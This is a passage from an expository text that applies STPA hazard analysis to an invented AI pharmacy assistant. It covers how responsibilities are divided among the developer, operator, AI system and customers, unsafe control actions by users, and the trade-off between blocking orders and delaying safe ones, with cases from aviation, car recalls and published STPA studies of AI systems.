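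An answer such as "take two tablets" is harder to classify, because many customers will do it. According to Leveson and Thomas, a mistake about who controls whom usually has little effect on the results. An analyst who records the answer as feedback will still ask what happens if it is wrong or late, but while writing loss scenarios rather than while listing unsafe control actions.

### Dividing the constraints among the parties

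The next step is to decide what each party must do so that together they enforce the system-level constraints. One constraint may require several parties to enforce it. Leveson and Thomas give eight sample responsibilities for the airliner's brakes. Seven of them, involving the brakes, the brake computer and the crew, help to enforce the constraint that the aircraft must slow down soon enough after landing.

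Only one of the eight responsibilities, which belongs to the crew, covers the constraint against slowing down after V1, the speed beyond which the aircraft has to take off. Autobrake could also violate that constraint. The list is a sample and isn't presented as complete, and the problem does appear at the next step of the analysis, in the unsafe control action where Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff. But the example shows why Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to review the responsibilities for gaps and conflicts.

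A first draft for the pharmacy might look like this. (Laws and contracts may divide the duties of a real service differently.)

| Party | Responsibility | Constraint | What it can do | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find out where the model answers questions about medicines badly, and correct it or restrict its use | SC-1 | Update the model; set rules for its use | Test results; incident reports |
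| Operator | Keep the order limits in line with prescriptions | SC-1, SC-2 | Change the limits | Order records |
| Operator | Correct the assistant or switch it off when its answers are wrong | SC-1 | Change its instructions; switch it off | Conversation records; complaints |
| Operator | Give the assistant only the record of the customer who has signed in | SC-3 | Connect or disconnect data | Conversation records; error alerts |
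| AI system | Answer from the chain's approved information, and refer the customer to a pharmacist when that doesn't settle the question | SC-1 | Answer or refer | The question; the approved information |
| AI system | Submit the order that the customer confirmed, and report whether it went through | SC-2 | Submit, change or cancel an order | Prescription details; acceptance or refusal |
| Ordering system | Hold any order outside the limits and alert a pharmacist | SC-1, SC-2 | Hold or release a pack | The order; the limits |
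| User | Mention medicines from elsewhere when asking about a combination | SC-1 | Add them to the question | The packets at home |
| User | Check the medicine and its strength before confirming an order | SC-1, SC-2 | Confirm or cancel | The order summary; the old packet |
| User | Sign out on a shared computer | SC-3 | Sign out | The account name on the screen |
| User | Check that an answer about combining medicines is right before acting on it | SC-1 | Take the medicine or not; ask a pharmacist | The answer; the leaflet in the box |

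Two of the parties are programs. They can have responsibilities because in STPA a responsibility is a share of the safety constraints, and a brake computer can have one without being blamed for a crash. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on how to design AI systems that people can direct, uses the word more broadly and treats responsibility as something that only humans have. The two uses are compatible if the analyst also records who can change the program. When the assistant fails to refer a customer to a pharmacist, for example, the chain can rewrite the assistant's instructions and the developer can retrain the model.

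In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) count tracing a harm to the people who can reduce it among the main benefits of using STPA on AI systems. Sometimes the analysis doesn't identify anyone. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) built a control structure for a typical AI developer from published documents and found four control actions with no named party to carry them out, including the authority to pause or restrict an AI system. The companies may well have somebody in that role without saying so in public.

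### Four questions about each assignment

A party can be assigned a responsibility that it is unable to carry out. Leveson lists four conditions for controlling a process: a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of it, and a way to observe its state. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013), writing about safety management, give nearly the same list, with a "preference function" in place of the goal.

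Neither list includes authority. An engineer designing a thermostat does not need to ask whether it is allowed to turn on the heating, but authority matters when the controllers are people and companies. *Meaningful human control* states that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Ability includes having enough time to act, so a driver whose car warns them only at the last second has full authority but hardly any control.

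Combining these ideas gives four questions for each row of the responsibility table:

- Authority: does the party have the right to decide this?
- Control action: can it do something that makes a difference, and do it in time?
- Feedback: can it see the state of affairs that the responsibility is about?
- Process model: does it understand what it sees well enough to choose correctly?

Customers can be assigned the responsibility of checking an order before they confirm it. They have the right to cancel their own orders, and the screen gives them a button for it. They can compare the summary with the packet at home, which requires only matching two names and two numbers. The assignment would fail for lack of adequate feedback if the summary left out the strength or showed a brand name where the packet shows the drug's name.

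The table's last row makes customers responsible for checking an answer about combining medicines before they act on it, which does not work. Suppose a customer takes apixaban, which prevents blood clots, and asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Together the two drugs raise the risk of serious bleeding, but the assistant answers that the combination is fine.

The customer has the authority to decide what to swallow and a control action, which is to leave the ibuprofen in its box. But their main feedback is the answer they are supposed to be checking. The leaflet in the box is independent, but its warning may list "anticoagulants" rather than apixaban. The customer can then use it only if they know that apixaban is an anticoagulant, and a customer who knew that might not have needed to ask.

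If the chain printed "always check with a pharmacist" under every answer, some customers might call, but a pharmacist would then do the checking, and the chain would have to employ enough pharmacists to answer the phone. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises software teams to assign responsibility only where control exists. In the pharmacy, that means moving most of the check to the operator. The ordering system already has apixaban on the customer's record, so the chain can add an automatic check of drug combinations and instruct the assistant to use the result. The customer remains responsible for mentioning medicines from elsewhere, which nobody else can do, and the assistant can help by asking about them.

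Experts can also fail the test. If a pharmacist reviews repeat orders each morning but the packs leave overnight, the pharmacist has the authority, information and knowledge, but no timely control action. Jarmak calls a review "advisory" if it can record a rejection while the rejected action still goes ahead.

The test has two weaknesses. A diagram can't show whether customers understand what they see, which has to be tested by experiment. The test also omits Leveson's goal condition, on the assumption that the party wants to do what the table requires. A customer who is hoarding sleeping tablets may be able to give the assistant accurate information and still lie to it.

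### Are users inside the system?

The rule that the system boundary includes whatever designers have "some control" over doesn't clearly settle whether users are inside it. The chain has some control over its customers through the screen design, guidance on using the assistant, the terms they accept and their account limits. But Leveson and Thomas also say the environment can include things over which designers have "only partial control or no control at all", and this describes customers too.

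The chain's controls also work in different ways. A screen can leave out the button for a double order, and an account limit can block a second order. Both restrict what the software will do, whatever the customer wants. Guidance and terms of use are meant to change the customer's behaviour, but a member of the public can ignore them.

Rismani and colleagues explain the boundary rule with a roofing company, which can put up fences on the roof it is repairing but not on the neighbour's. Carlucci and colleagues draw the boundary around the developer's own organisation, where most of the AI system's users are employees. An employer can train its staff and restrict their access, so it is easier to justify counting them as part of the system. Carlucci and colleagues add that other analysts using the same sources could plausibly draw a different structure.

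Leveson calls the position of the system boundary arbitrary, but it affects what counts as a hazard and what designers are responsible for. If the pharmacy's customers are outside the boundary, "a customer takes too much of a medicine" is no longer a state of the system. Designers have to restate the hazard as something like "the service has supplied medicines or advice that could harm a customer". The customer's behaviour then belongs to the worst-case environment, along with everything else the chain can't rely on.

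Moving the boundary also moves constraints from one party to another:

| What the customer does | Customer inside, as a controller | Customer outside, as worst-case environment |
|---|---|---|
| Forgets to mention a medicine from a hospital | The customer must mention it; the operator must have the assistant ask | The AI system must not call a combination safe if a missing medicine could change the answer |
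| Confirms the wrong strength | The customer must check the strength; the operator must show it beside the previous one | The ordering system must refuse any strength that differs from the prescription |
| Leaves a shared computer signed in | The customer must sign out; the operator must remind them | The AI system must ask for identification again before it shows any medicines |
| Pretends to have lost a pack | The customer must tell the truth | The ordering system must hold every early repeat order for a pharmacist |

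Including customers in the control structure gives the analyst a reason to look for the causes of their mistakes. A customer may confirm the wrong strength because the packet gives the dose in micrograms and the screen gives it in milligrams. An analyst who treats customers as part of the environment can assume that they will confirm anything, and may never discover that changing the unit would prevent most of the errors. Customers can also correct the system's mistakes. Someone who opens a pack and sees tablets of an unfamiliar colour is the last person able to notice a dispensing error, and a model in which customers always do the worst thing omits this check.

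A narrow boundary can cause problems too. Leveson gives the example of a spacecraft launch hazard that engineers might control through the spacecraft, the launch site, the procedures or some combination of them. If they consider only the spacecraft, they may have to make much larger compromises in its design. In the pharmacy, an assistant that can never rely on what customers tell it might have to send every question about combining medicines to a pharmacist. The queue could delay customers who need approval for an urgent order.

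The main argument for putting customers outside the control structure is that the chain can't enforce the constraints it gives them. "The customer must tell the truth" fills a gap in the table but doesn't stop anyone from lying. Such constraints are also tempting because the chain doesn't have to pay for them. An analyst who treats customers as environment has to find a reliable party instead, which usually means changing the software or involving a pharmacist.

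STPA's treatment of safeguards suggests a way to get most of the benefit of both. A customer's check is like the airliner's backup brakes, which don't justify ignoring an unsafe command from the brake computer. The analyst can therefore place customers inside the boundary and study why they make mistakes, but set constraints for the AI system and the ordering system as if the customer's check might fail. The customer should still check the strength, and the ordering system should still refuse an order for the wrong one. Placing customers inside the boundary adds little when they set out to deceive the service, because they are not making a mistake.

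### Gaps and conflicts between controllers

If the developer and the chain each analyse only their own organisation, they can leave a constraint unenforced. Suppose the developer updates the model and its answers about medicines change. The developer may expect the chain to test the assistant on these questions, while the chain assumes the developer has tested the update. Leveson describes the same misunderstanding in the loss of a Milstar military satellite. Its software load tape contained an error, and nobody had tested the software with the actual tape because each group thought another group was doing it.

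A different problem arises when two controllers act on the same thing, as when the chain and the customer both instruct the assistant. Leveson cites a study of the steel industry in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas where activities overlapped, although these areas were only a small part of the total. That figure can't be carried over to AI services, but the chain and its customers can want different things.

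For example, the chain may have told the assistant not to submit a repeat order until a week before the old supply runs out. A customer with three weeks' tablets left is about to go abroad for two months and asks for the next pack now. Always following the chain's instruction would leave this customer without tablets abroad, but an assistant that always agreed to early orders would let anyone build up a dangerous stock by saying they were going away.

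Leveson and Thomas list conflicting commands and a wrong priority scheme among the causes of hazards. In this case, any fixed ranking of the pharmacy chain and the customer will sometimes be wrong. When their instructions conflict, the assistant would do better to hold the order and pass it to a pharmacist, who can look at the prescription and has the authority to make an exception.

Leveson reports the researcher Faverge's suggestion that problems between departments grow with the number of management levels between their workers and a shared manager. The customer and the developer have no shared manager. If the developer has built the model to refuse questions about doses of strong painkillers, a pharmacist can't lift that limit for a cancer patient who needs an answer. The pharmacist can still answer the question in person because they are close at hand.

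Conflicts are more dangerous when nobody notices them. Leveson and Thomas describe a planned test in which a US Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was programmed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed, but apparently nobody involved knew this. An antenna stood between the dummy missile and the target, so the software fired a live one.

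A pharmacy assistant could do something similar while following a sensible instruction from the chain. Suppose the chain tells it to substitute an equivalent medicine whenever a brand is out of stock. A customer asks for the usual brand and receives a box with a different name. If the assistant doesn't explain the change, a customer who still has some of the old tablets may take both and double the dose. Both the instruction and the request were reasonable, but the customer had no feedback showing that one had overridden the other.

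Customers can receive conflicting instructions too, because they have several controllers above them. The chain sets their account limits, and the developer's rules may reach them through the chain's terms of use. Their doctor also tells them what to take, but the diagram omits the doctor because the chain doesn't control the doctor's practice. If the doctor halves a dose by telephone on a Friday and the prescription record isn't updated until Monday, the assistant will give the old dose to a customer who asks on Saturday.

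In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after their crews received conflicting instructions from air traffic control and from TCAS, the on-board collision warning system. One crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Leveson notes that the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source. A priority rule helps only if the people receiving the instructions know it. Even without any control over the doctor, the pharmacy could tell customers that a doctor's latest instruction overrides the assistant's answer, and could have the assistant show the date of the record it used.

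Engineers can search for conflicts of this kind before a service opens. The MIT thesis *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* uses the unsafe control actions already found for each controller to identify possible conflicts between controllers, with a case from the car industry. The pharmacy would have good reason to compare its assistant and its ordering system in this way, because the ordering system is older and its designers may have assumed that a trained employee would enter every order.

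## From a user's unsafe action to a constraint on the AI system

Customers of the invented pharmacy chain can put themselves in danger with ordinary requests, such as ordering a medicine at a dose their doctor has since reduced. To find out who should prevent the harm, an analyst lists when each customer action would be unsafe, then works out what the assistant, the chain and the developer must do if a customer acts unsafely.

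### What customers can get wrong

Customers control the assistant by requesting, confirming and cancelling orders. Suppose the chain now adds a standing approval, which lets a customer tell the assistant to reorder a medicine every month without asking again. In the table, each of these four control actions is checked against the four types of unsafe control action (UCA). H-1 is the hazard that a customer takes too much of a medicine or a harmful combination, and H-2 is the hazard that a customer runs out of a medicine.

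| Control action | Not provided | Provided | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request an order | U-1: no request when a regular medicine is about to run out (H-2) | U-2: requests another pack while they still have plenty (H-1) | U-3: requests a pack too late for it to arrive before the last tablet (H-2) | Does not apply |
| Confirm an order | U-4: no confirmation of a correct order for a medicine about to run out (H-2) | U-5: confirms the wrong strength (H-1) | U-6: confirms a summary after the doctor has changed the dose it shows (H-1) | Does not apply |
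| Cancel an order | U-7: no cancellation of a waiting order when the doctor has stopped the medicine (H-1) | U-8: cancels the only order for a medicine they still need (H-2) | U-9: cancels the old order before the pharmacy has accepted its replacement (H-2) | Does not apply |
| Give a standing approval | Covered by U-1, since the customer can still order by hand | U-10: approves repeats of a medicine meant for one short course (H-1) | U-11: approves repeats before the doctor has settled the dose (H-1) | U-12: leaves the approval on after the prescription has changed (H-1) |

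None of the entries leads to H-3, the disclosure of someone's medicines, because customers cause that through other actions, such as staying signed in on a shared computer.

Several entries are omissions. In U-1 and U-7 the customer sends the assistant nothing, so a check on incoming requests can't detect them. U-12 is probably the easiest to commit, because the customer only has to forget an approval given months ago.

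### Why a rule for the customer is not enough

The next table inverts each UCA into a constraint on the customer. The chain can't enforce these constraints, so for each one the last column gives a constraint that another party could uphold.

| UCA | The customer must | Why that may fail | Constraint on another party |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-1 | Order before a regular medicine runs out | Forgets, or is too ill | The AI system must send a reminder when the last pack should be nearly finished |
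| U-2 | Not order more than they need | Has forgotten the last order, or wants extra | The ordering system must hold a repeat order that comes too early for the prescribed dose |
| U-3 | Leave time for delivery | Doesn't know how long it takes | The AI system must give the delivery date and offer collection if that is too late |
| U-4 | Confirm a correct order in time | Thinks the request was enough | The AI system must tell the customer that the order has not gone through |
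| U-5 | Not confirm the wrong strength | Doesn't notice the difference | The ordering system must refuse a strength that differs from the prescription |
| U-6 | Not confirm an outdated summary | Can't see that it is outdated | The AI system must read the prescription again before submitting the order |
| U-7 | Cancel a waiting order for a stopped medicine | Has forgotten the order | The operator must check waiting orders whenever a prescription changes |
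| U-8 | Not cancel an order they still need | Means a different order | The AI system must name the medicine before cancelling it |
| U-9 | Keep the old order until the pharmacy accepts the new one | Takes acceptance for granted | The AI system must not cancel the old order until then |
| U-10 | Not approve repeats of a short course | Doesn't know how long treatment lasts | The operator must offer standing approvals only for long-term prescriptions |
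| U-11 | Wait until the dose is settled | Expects the first dose to stay | The operator must require two orders at the same dose first |
| U-12 | End the approval when the prescription changes | Has forgotten the approval | The AI system must not reorder under an approval given for a different prescription |

Some of these constraints are more reliable than others. The ordering system can refuse an order for the wrong strength of a medicine whatever the customer does, but a reminder works only if the customer acts on it. For a medicine that is dangerous to miss, such as one that prevents epileptic seizures, the chain might have a pharmacist phone anyone who ignores the reminder.

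The developer is missing from the last column because it can't see anyone's prescription. But the constraints on the AI system hold only if the model follows the chain's instructions. For example, a customer may write "I've told you twice, just send it", and the model might treat this as confirmation of an order the customer hasn't read. So the developer has to test whether the model still follows an operator's rules when a user objects to them, and to warn operators before an update changes the model's behavior.

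### Control without obedience

When one controller's unsafe command leads a second controller to give an unsafe command, Leveson and Thomas expect the analyst to have already dealt with the problem while examining the first controller. This approach works for an airline, which can train the crew that gives the first command. For the pharmacy, the same approach produces only a rule that customers might ignore, so the analyst has to return to the assistant and decide what it should do with the unsafe instruction.

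An assistant that declines an instruction is still under the customer's control in the sense STPA uses. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from obedience. In their example, air traffic control has authority over pilots, but pilots can disregard an instruction when they need to keep the flight safe. The comparison is imperfect because a pilot judges the situation at the time, whereas a program that blocks an order usually applies a rule that somebody wrote in advance.

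People also have good reasons not to follow software's recommendations. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers an alert that recommended medicines to doctors treating high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The doctors overrode more than half of the alerts, most often because they wanted to repeat the measurement, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient first. A system that forced them to comply would have made them write prescriptions they had sound reasons to delay.

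The forgotten standing approval shows how a constraint on the AI system follows from the customer's UCA:

1. The customer's UCA is U-12: the customer leaves a standing approval on after the prescription has changed.
2. The customer's constraint is to end the approval when the prescription changes. Customers have the authority and a button for it, but nothing reminds them that the approval exists.
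3. The approval is an input to the AI system, which can now commit a UCA of its own: it submits a repeat order when the prescription has changed since the customer approved it.
4. The AI system's constraint is not to submit an order in that situation.
5. The AI system needs this in terms it can detect. When a customer gives a standing approval, it must store the medicine, strength and daily dose. Before each order it must compare them with the current prescription record, and it must not submit the order unless all three match.

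Even then, the AI system can check only the prescription record, which may lag behind the doctor's decision. If a doctor has changed a dose by telephone and the record hasn't been updated, an order under the old approval will still pass. The chain could reduce this risk by making standing approvals expire after three months, or by asking customers before each dispatch whether their doctor has changed anything.

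A new check also needs its own analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to systems built on machine learning, gives the example of pilots who can't judge distance reliably. The analyst may add an automated warning system, and then repeats the analysis with that system in the control structure. The paper also gives an example of an unsafe check, one that suppresses correct answers. Similarly, if a doctor's surgery re-entered an unchanged prescription in different units, the pharmacy's comparison could stop the assistant from reordering, and a customer who relied on the standing approval might run out of tablets without knowing why.

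A language model may not always follow a written instruction, so Doshi and colleagues want separate software to intercept each command before it takes effect. In the pharmacy, the ordering system can make the comparison itself and reject the order, regardless of how the assistant interpreted the conversation.

They also recommend building AI systems for narrow tasks, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for a general-purpose system. The pharmacy assistant handles a few kinds of order, and each prescription has a strength and a dose to compare. An office assistant told to "tidy up this folder" has no record of which files its user still needs, so the derivation may stop at a constraint that no program can check.

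### Five ways to deal with an unsafe request

Suppose a doctor has halved a customer's dose by changing the prescription from 10 mg tablets to 5 mg tablets. The record is up to date, but the customer asks for the 10 mg tablets again. The pharmacy chain could correct the customer's belief, ask for confirmation, hold or refuse the order, make it reversible, or refer it to a pharmacist.

Correcting the belief deals with the cause. The assistant can explain that the doctor changed the dose on Monday and show both strengths. The explanation may also stop the customer from finishing the 10 mg tablets already at home, which blocking new orders cannot do. But it works only if the customer reads it, understands it and has no reason to ignore it.

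Asking for confirmation returns the decision to a customer whose belief hasn't changed, so a customer who thinks 10 mg is correct will confirm 10 mg. Confirmation is more useful when the assistant has misunderstood the request, because the customer then knows something the assistant doesn't.

A confirmation also covers only what the question mentions. Doshi and colleagues describe an AI system that manages a calendar. A user's appointment at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases clashes with a work meeting. The system asks whether to move the meeting, and the user agrees. It then emails a colleague about the change and discloses the reason. The user had approved a new time for the meeting, but the system had not asked what the email should say.

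The ordering system can stop the order by comparing 10 mg with 5 mg, whatever the customer believes. It can either refuse the order, which leaves the customer to start again, or hold it until someone decides. For a medicine the customer needs, a hold is usually safer, provided that someone is on duty to decide.

The chain could make an order reversible by giving the customer two hours to cancel before packing it. This blocks nobody, but a customer who still thinks 10 mg is right has no reason to cancel, so the delay helps only if new information arrives during those two hours. The delay also has to come before the irreversible step, which in a pharmacy is swallowing the tablet.

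A pharmacist can find out things that no rule anticipated, for example that the doctor may have told the customer to cut the old 10 mg tablets in half until the packet is empty. But referral is slow and pharmacists don't work overnight, so the constraint needs a deadline. In their constraints for the brakes, Leveson and Thomas write "TBD seconds" where engineers still have to set a limit. The chain would need a similar limit on how long a pharmacist may take to decide on a held order, and it should be shorter for a customer who has few tablets left.

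The chain can also combine these methods. Doshi and colleagues propose four kinds of rule, under which the software always blocks an action, requires it, allows it without asking, or asks the user about it. In the pharmacy, the ordering system could always block a strength that isn't on the prescription, require a message to the customer after every cancellation, and let routine repeats through. The assistant would then ask for confirmation only where the customer's wishes are unclear. Doshi and colleagues want to reserve these questions for decisions that could lead to a loss, because people who receive too many may stop reading them.

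### Mistakes and deliberate misuse

Two customers may each ask for another pack of sleeping tablets a week after receiving the last one. One has forgotten the earlier order, and the other wants tablets to sell. In both cases, the UCA is that the customer requests another pack while they still have plenty, and the resulting hazard is that someone has too many tablets.

The loss scenarios differ for the two customers. The forgetful customer has a false belief about how many tablets are at home, so the analyst looks for the missing feedback. The customer who wants to sell the tablets knows how many there are, so the analyst has to explain the request by that customer's goal.

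Leveson and Thomas handle security similarly, by adding causes and leaving the UCAs unchanged. But their adversary usually interferes with an honest controller from outside, as with the faked wheel-speed signal. A customer who lies to the assistant is both a controller and an adversary. The handbook's questions still apply to the false information, but they don't cover the customer's reasons for supplying it.

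Better feedback helps only the customer who has made a mistake. A message saying "you should have three weeks' tablets left" will probably remind the forgetful customer to look in the cupboard. The other customer already knows this, and will confirm the order and won't use the chance to cancel it. A hold can stop both customers, because the ordering system compares the request with its own dispatch records. Referral can also work if the pharmacist checks those records and doesn't just ask the customer what happened.

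An honest customer needs to know why the pharmacy held an order, to correct an error or call the doctor, but the same explanation may show a dishonest customer what to say next time. The pharmacy chain can reduce this problem by basing the constraint on facts that customers can't change by typing, such as the date of the last dispatch. It can then explain the rule openly, because knowing it doesn't help anyone get round it.

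Some customers fit neither description. A person in severe pain may take more than the prescribed dose because that dose no longer works, and may hide this for fear of losing the prescription. The person breaks the rule deliberately, but a refusal would leave the pain untreated. A pharmacist who asks about the pain could arrange for the doctor to review the dose.

Measures against deliberate misuse can also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Such movement was easy to detect, but it was a poor sign of theft on an island coast, where customers took the cars on ferries. When they switched off the engines and the ferries sailed, the devices disabled every car. The ferry service stopped until tow trucks could remove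 the cars.

### When the block causes the harm

The software that locks an aircraft's thrust reversers in flight must detect a landing before it releases them, and it can fail to detect one when the pilots most need to brake.

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its right wheels touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, but the left wheels didn't register contact until nine seconds and about 755 metres later. The software released the reversers only when both main legs carried weight, and the pilots could not override it. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died. Leveson and Thomas describe what appears to be the same accident, without naming the flight.

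The lock was only one of the causes. The crew had approached about 20 knots faster than usual because other pilots had reported sudden changes in the wind, and they did not respond to a strong tailwind. They could also have abandoned the landing and tried again.

The Tupolev accident in Moscow in 2012 had more causes than the handbook's short account suggests. According to IAC's *TU-204 RA-64047 29.12.2012* (2013), the official investigation report, five people died. Under the manual, the crew should have moved the lever to low reverse first and checked that the reversers had opened, but they pulled it to maximum in one movement. Because the reverser control and locking mechanism was also badly adjusted, the engines produced forward thrust at about 90% power with the reversers still closed.

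Two seconds later the flight engineer reported that the reversers had not opened, but the lever stayed at maximum for about eight seconds in all. The aircraft sped up from just over 200 km/h to 240 km/h. The extra speed took weight off the wheels, making the switches even less likely to register a landing. The crew could have raised the spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift) by hand, but did not. The spoilers rose only after the aircraft had run off the runway, when rough ground and snow had slowed it enough to put weight on both legs.

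An override might have helped the crew in Warsaw, who had none, but the crew in Moscow had a manual control for the spoilers and didn't use it. A way to bypass a block is therefore of little use unless people know the block has taken effect and what to do about it. If the pharmacy holds an order, it should tell the customer immediately and give them a way to reach a pharmacist.

The Moscow accident also shows the danger of carrying out only half of a command, since the aircraft applied engine power without deploying the reversers. A pharmacy could make a similar error when a customer replaces one order with another. If the assistant cancels the old order and the ordering system then holds the new one, the customer has no tablets on the way. The constraint for U-9 prevents this by requiring the assistant to keep the old order until the ordering system accepts the replacement.

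An analyst can find these problems by checking the blocking software for more than one type of UCA. The software acts unsafely if it opens the reversers in flight, but also if it keeps them locked on the runway when the pilots need them. Likewise, the pharmacy needs a constraint specifying when it must send an order as well as one specifying when it must not.

Medicine has evidence on both sides. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies of software that warns doctors about a prescription, and almost all of them reported better prescribing. But one alert came close to preventing doctors from ordering warfarin, which stops blood clots, together with a particular antibiotic, and it delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Surgical wound infections rose after a hospital introduced another alert, meant to shorten the use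 of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

Even an accurate check can stop far more safe orders than unsafe ones. Suppose that customers place 100,000 orders in a month, of which 100 are unsafe. The ordering system's check catches 95% of the unsafe orders and wrongly holds 2% of the safe ones. These invented figures give the following results:

| | Unsafe orders | Safe orders | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
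| Placed | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Held | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Sent | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |

Only about one in 22 held orders is unsafe. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take about 105 hours of pharmacist time a month, and a pharmacist who approves nearly every order may become less careful.

The check prevents 95 unsafe orders but causes 1,998 unnecessary delays, or about 21 for each unsafe order it stops. It does more good than harm only if the average delay is less than about one twenty-first as harmful as an unsafe order. Most delays would easily meet that test, since a customer with three weeks of tablets left loses nothing by waiting a day, but a delay may seriously harm a customer who has just taken the last tablet.

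The chain can use the date of each customer's last order to estimate how many tablets they have left. If one in ten of the wrongly delayed customers has less than three days' supply, about 200 people need a quick answer, and a pharmacist can deal with their orders first.

STPA doesn't supply any of these rates, so the chain has to measure them. It could run the check for a month without letting it block anything, and have pharmacists review the orders the check would have held and a sample of those it would have sent.

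### Securing a car when the driver gets out

In cars, preventing the consequences of a user's mistake can take almost no effort. *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions* (Thomas, 2018) contrasts the Audi A8, which sets its own parking brake if the driver gets out, with Fiat Chrysler cars that had a similar spring-back gear selector. Fiat Chrysler initially relied on the driver to notice that the car was not in Park.

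Those cars did have features meant to correct the driver's belief. They sounded chimes and displayed warnings when a driver opened the door with the car out of Park. The engine also would not shut off unless the car was in Park, which was meant to remind the driver to select it. NHTSA (2016), the US road safety regulator, still counted 266 crashes and 68 injuries among about 812,000 recalled vehicles. Some drivers pressed the button to stop the engine, didn't notice that it was still running, and got out. Earlier that year, NHTSA had pointed out that keeping the engine running could not protect those drivers, or drivers who left it running on purpose.

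The recall added software that puts the car in Park automatically. NHTSA lists the conditions that trigger it when a driver is getting out: the car is not in Park, it is moving at 1.2 miles per hour or less, the seat belt is unbuckled, the door is open and nobody is pressing the brake pedal. The car can detect all of these without information about what the driver believes.

A second rule applies when the driver presses the button to stop the engine. If the car is almost stationary, the software now selects Park before shutting the engine off, so the driver gets the intended result safely. When a customer asks for the old strength, a pharmacy assistant could similarly offer to order the strength the doctor now prescribes.

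Automatic securing also seems to work with other selectors. NHTSA (2024) closed an investigation of about 1.28 million vehicles with a rotary gear selector after finding no design or manufacturing defect that explained why they rolled away. Fiat Chrysler had offered owners a remedy that secures the vehicle when a driver tries to get out without reaching Park. NHTSA monitored the vehicles and found that they rolled away less often. The remaining incidents occurred at rates similar to other vehicles' and had causes such as slippery surfaces and mechanical failures. This suggests that designers can prevent harm from a user's mistake even when they find nothing wrong with the control the user operated, although it wasn't a controlled experiment.

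Thomas notes that a supplier designed the Fiat Chrysler selector, but the carmaker remained responsible for integrating it into the car. A pharmacy chain that buys access to a model is in a similar position. The model's developer may never learn that the chain offers standing approvals, so the chain has to make sure that wrong doses don't keep going out under a forgotten one.

A stationary car is usually safer in Park, and if the car selects Park unnecessarily, the driver loses a few seconds. The pharmacy has no equivalent, because it can harm a customer either by sending tablets or by withholding them. The closest option might be to send a few days' supply at the currently prescribed strength while a pharmacist checks the rest of the order. That would protect many customers whose orders were held by mistake, but it wouldn't be suitable for a medicine that is dangerous even in small excess.

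## Published STPA studies of AI systems, and tests of the method

The pharmacy assistant is invented, and its customers make only the mistakes needed for the example. Analysts have also applied STPA to AI systems that people are building or already using, including a warning system in a Dutch hospital and a benefits tool in a Dutch city. These studies show where analysts place the user in models of real systems, but they contain much less evidence about how many dangers the method misses.

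### Three AI systems and their users

Rismani and colleagues carried out the broadest of these studies. They applied STPA to three AI systems and used what they learned to write PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for AI developers who have no training in system safety.

The first system warns hospital staff that a premature baby may be developing late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection that appears after the first week of life. It uses linear regression, a simple statistical model, and is meant to raise the alarm before doctors suspect anything. The second uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves its choices by trial and reward, to set insulin doses for people with diabetes. It is meant for an artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood sugar and pumps insulin. The third is an image generator that a filmmaker uses to turn written prompts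 into storyboard pictures.

Rismani and colleagues drew three diagrams for each system, nine in all. For the sepsis warning and the image generator, the diagrams cover the training data, the building of the model or product, and its use. For the insulin system they cover the running device, the design of the algorithm and the patient's care. The users end up in very different places:

| AI system | User | Place in the diagram | The user's control actions |
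|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Physician | Above the warning system if its use is optional, below it if its use is compulsory | Order a blood culture; diagnose and prescribe |
| Insulin dosing | Patient | Below the device, the caregiver and the physician | None |
| Storyboard images | Filmmaker | Below the client, above the image generator | Write prompts |

The analysts knew some of these users much better than others. For the sepsis warning, the lead author relied mainly on a published paper and spoke to people who had built the system. For the insulin system, the lead author met regularly with two reinforcement learning researchers over several months. Only the storyboard case drew directly on users, through eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, including artists and image-generator developers.

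Two of the AI systems also had no real users yet. The hospital was running the sepsis warning in the background for research, and clinicians did not act on it. The insulin algorithm was still at the research stage. The unsafe control actions (UCAs) listed for physicians and caregivers in these analyses are therefore predictions.

The patient with the artificial pancreas has the least to do. In the diagram of the running device, a glucose monitor reports to the algorithm, the algorithm sets the amount and timing of the dose, and the pump delivers it. Rismani and colleagues found 17 UCAs in this diagram, such as too large a dose or a late one, and all of them are by the devices. In the diagram of the patient's care, a caregiver may fail to step in when the device malfunctions, and a physician may prescribe the device to someone it doesn't suit.

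A person with diabetes still decides what to eat and when to exercise, and both affect how much insulin the body needs. An analyst could therefore model the patient as a controller of their own blood sugar, just as the pharmacy's customers control their use of medicines. Rismani and colleagues list comfort and autonomy among the things the patient could lose. But a diagram that gives the patient no control actions can't show which decisions the patient has lost, or what happens if the patient makes a decision that the algorithm doesn't account for.

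The filmmaker has more control. The storyboard analysis gives nine UCAs, divided among the client, the filmmaker and what the finished video conveys to its viewers. For example, a client may set vague goals, or a filmmaker may write a prompt that the generator can't interpret. Some causes have little to do with the filmmaker's skill. An artist from a marginalised group may get worse pictures because of bias in the model's training, however well they write the prompt.

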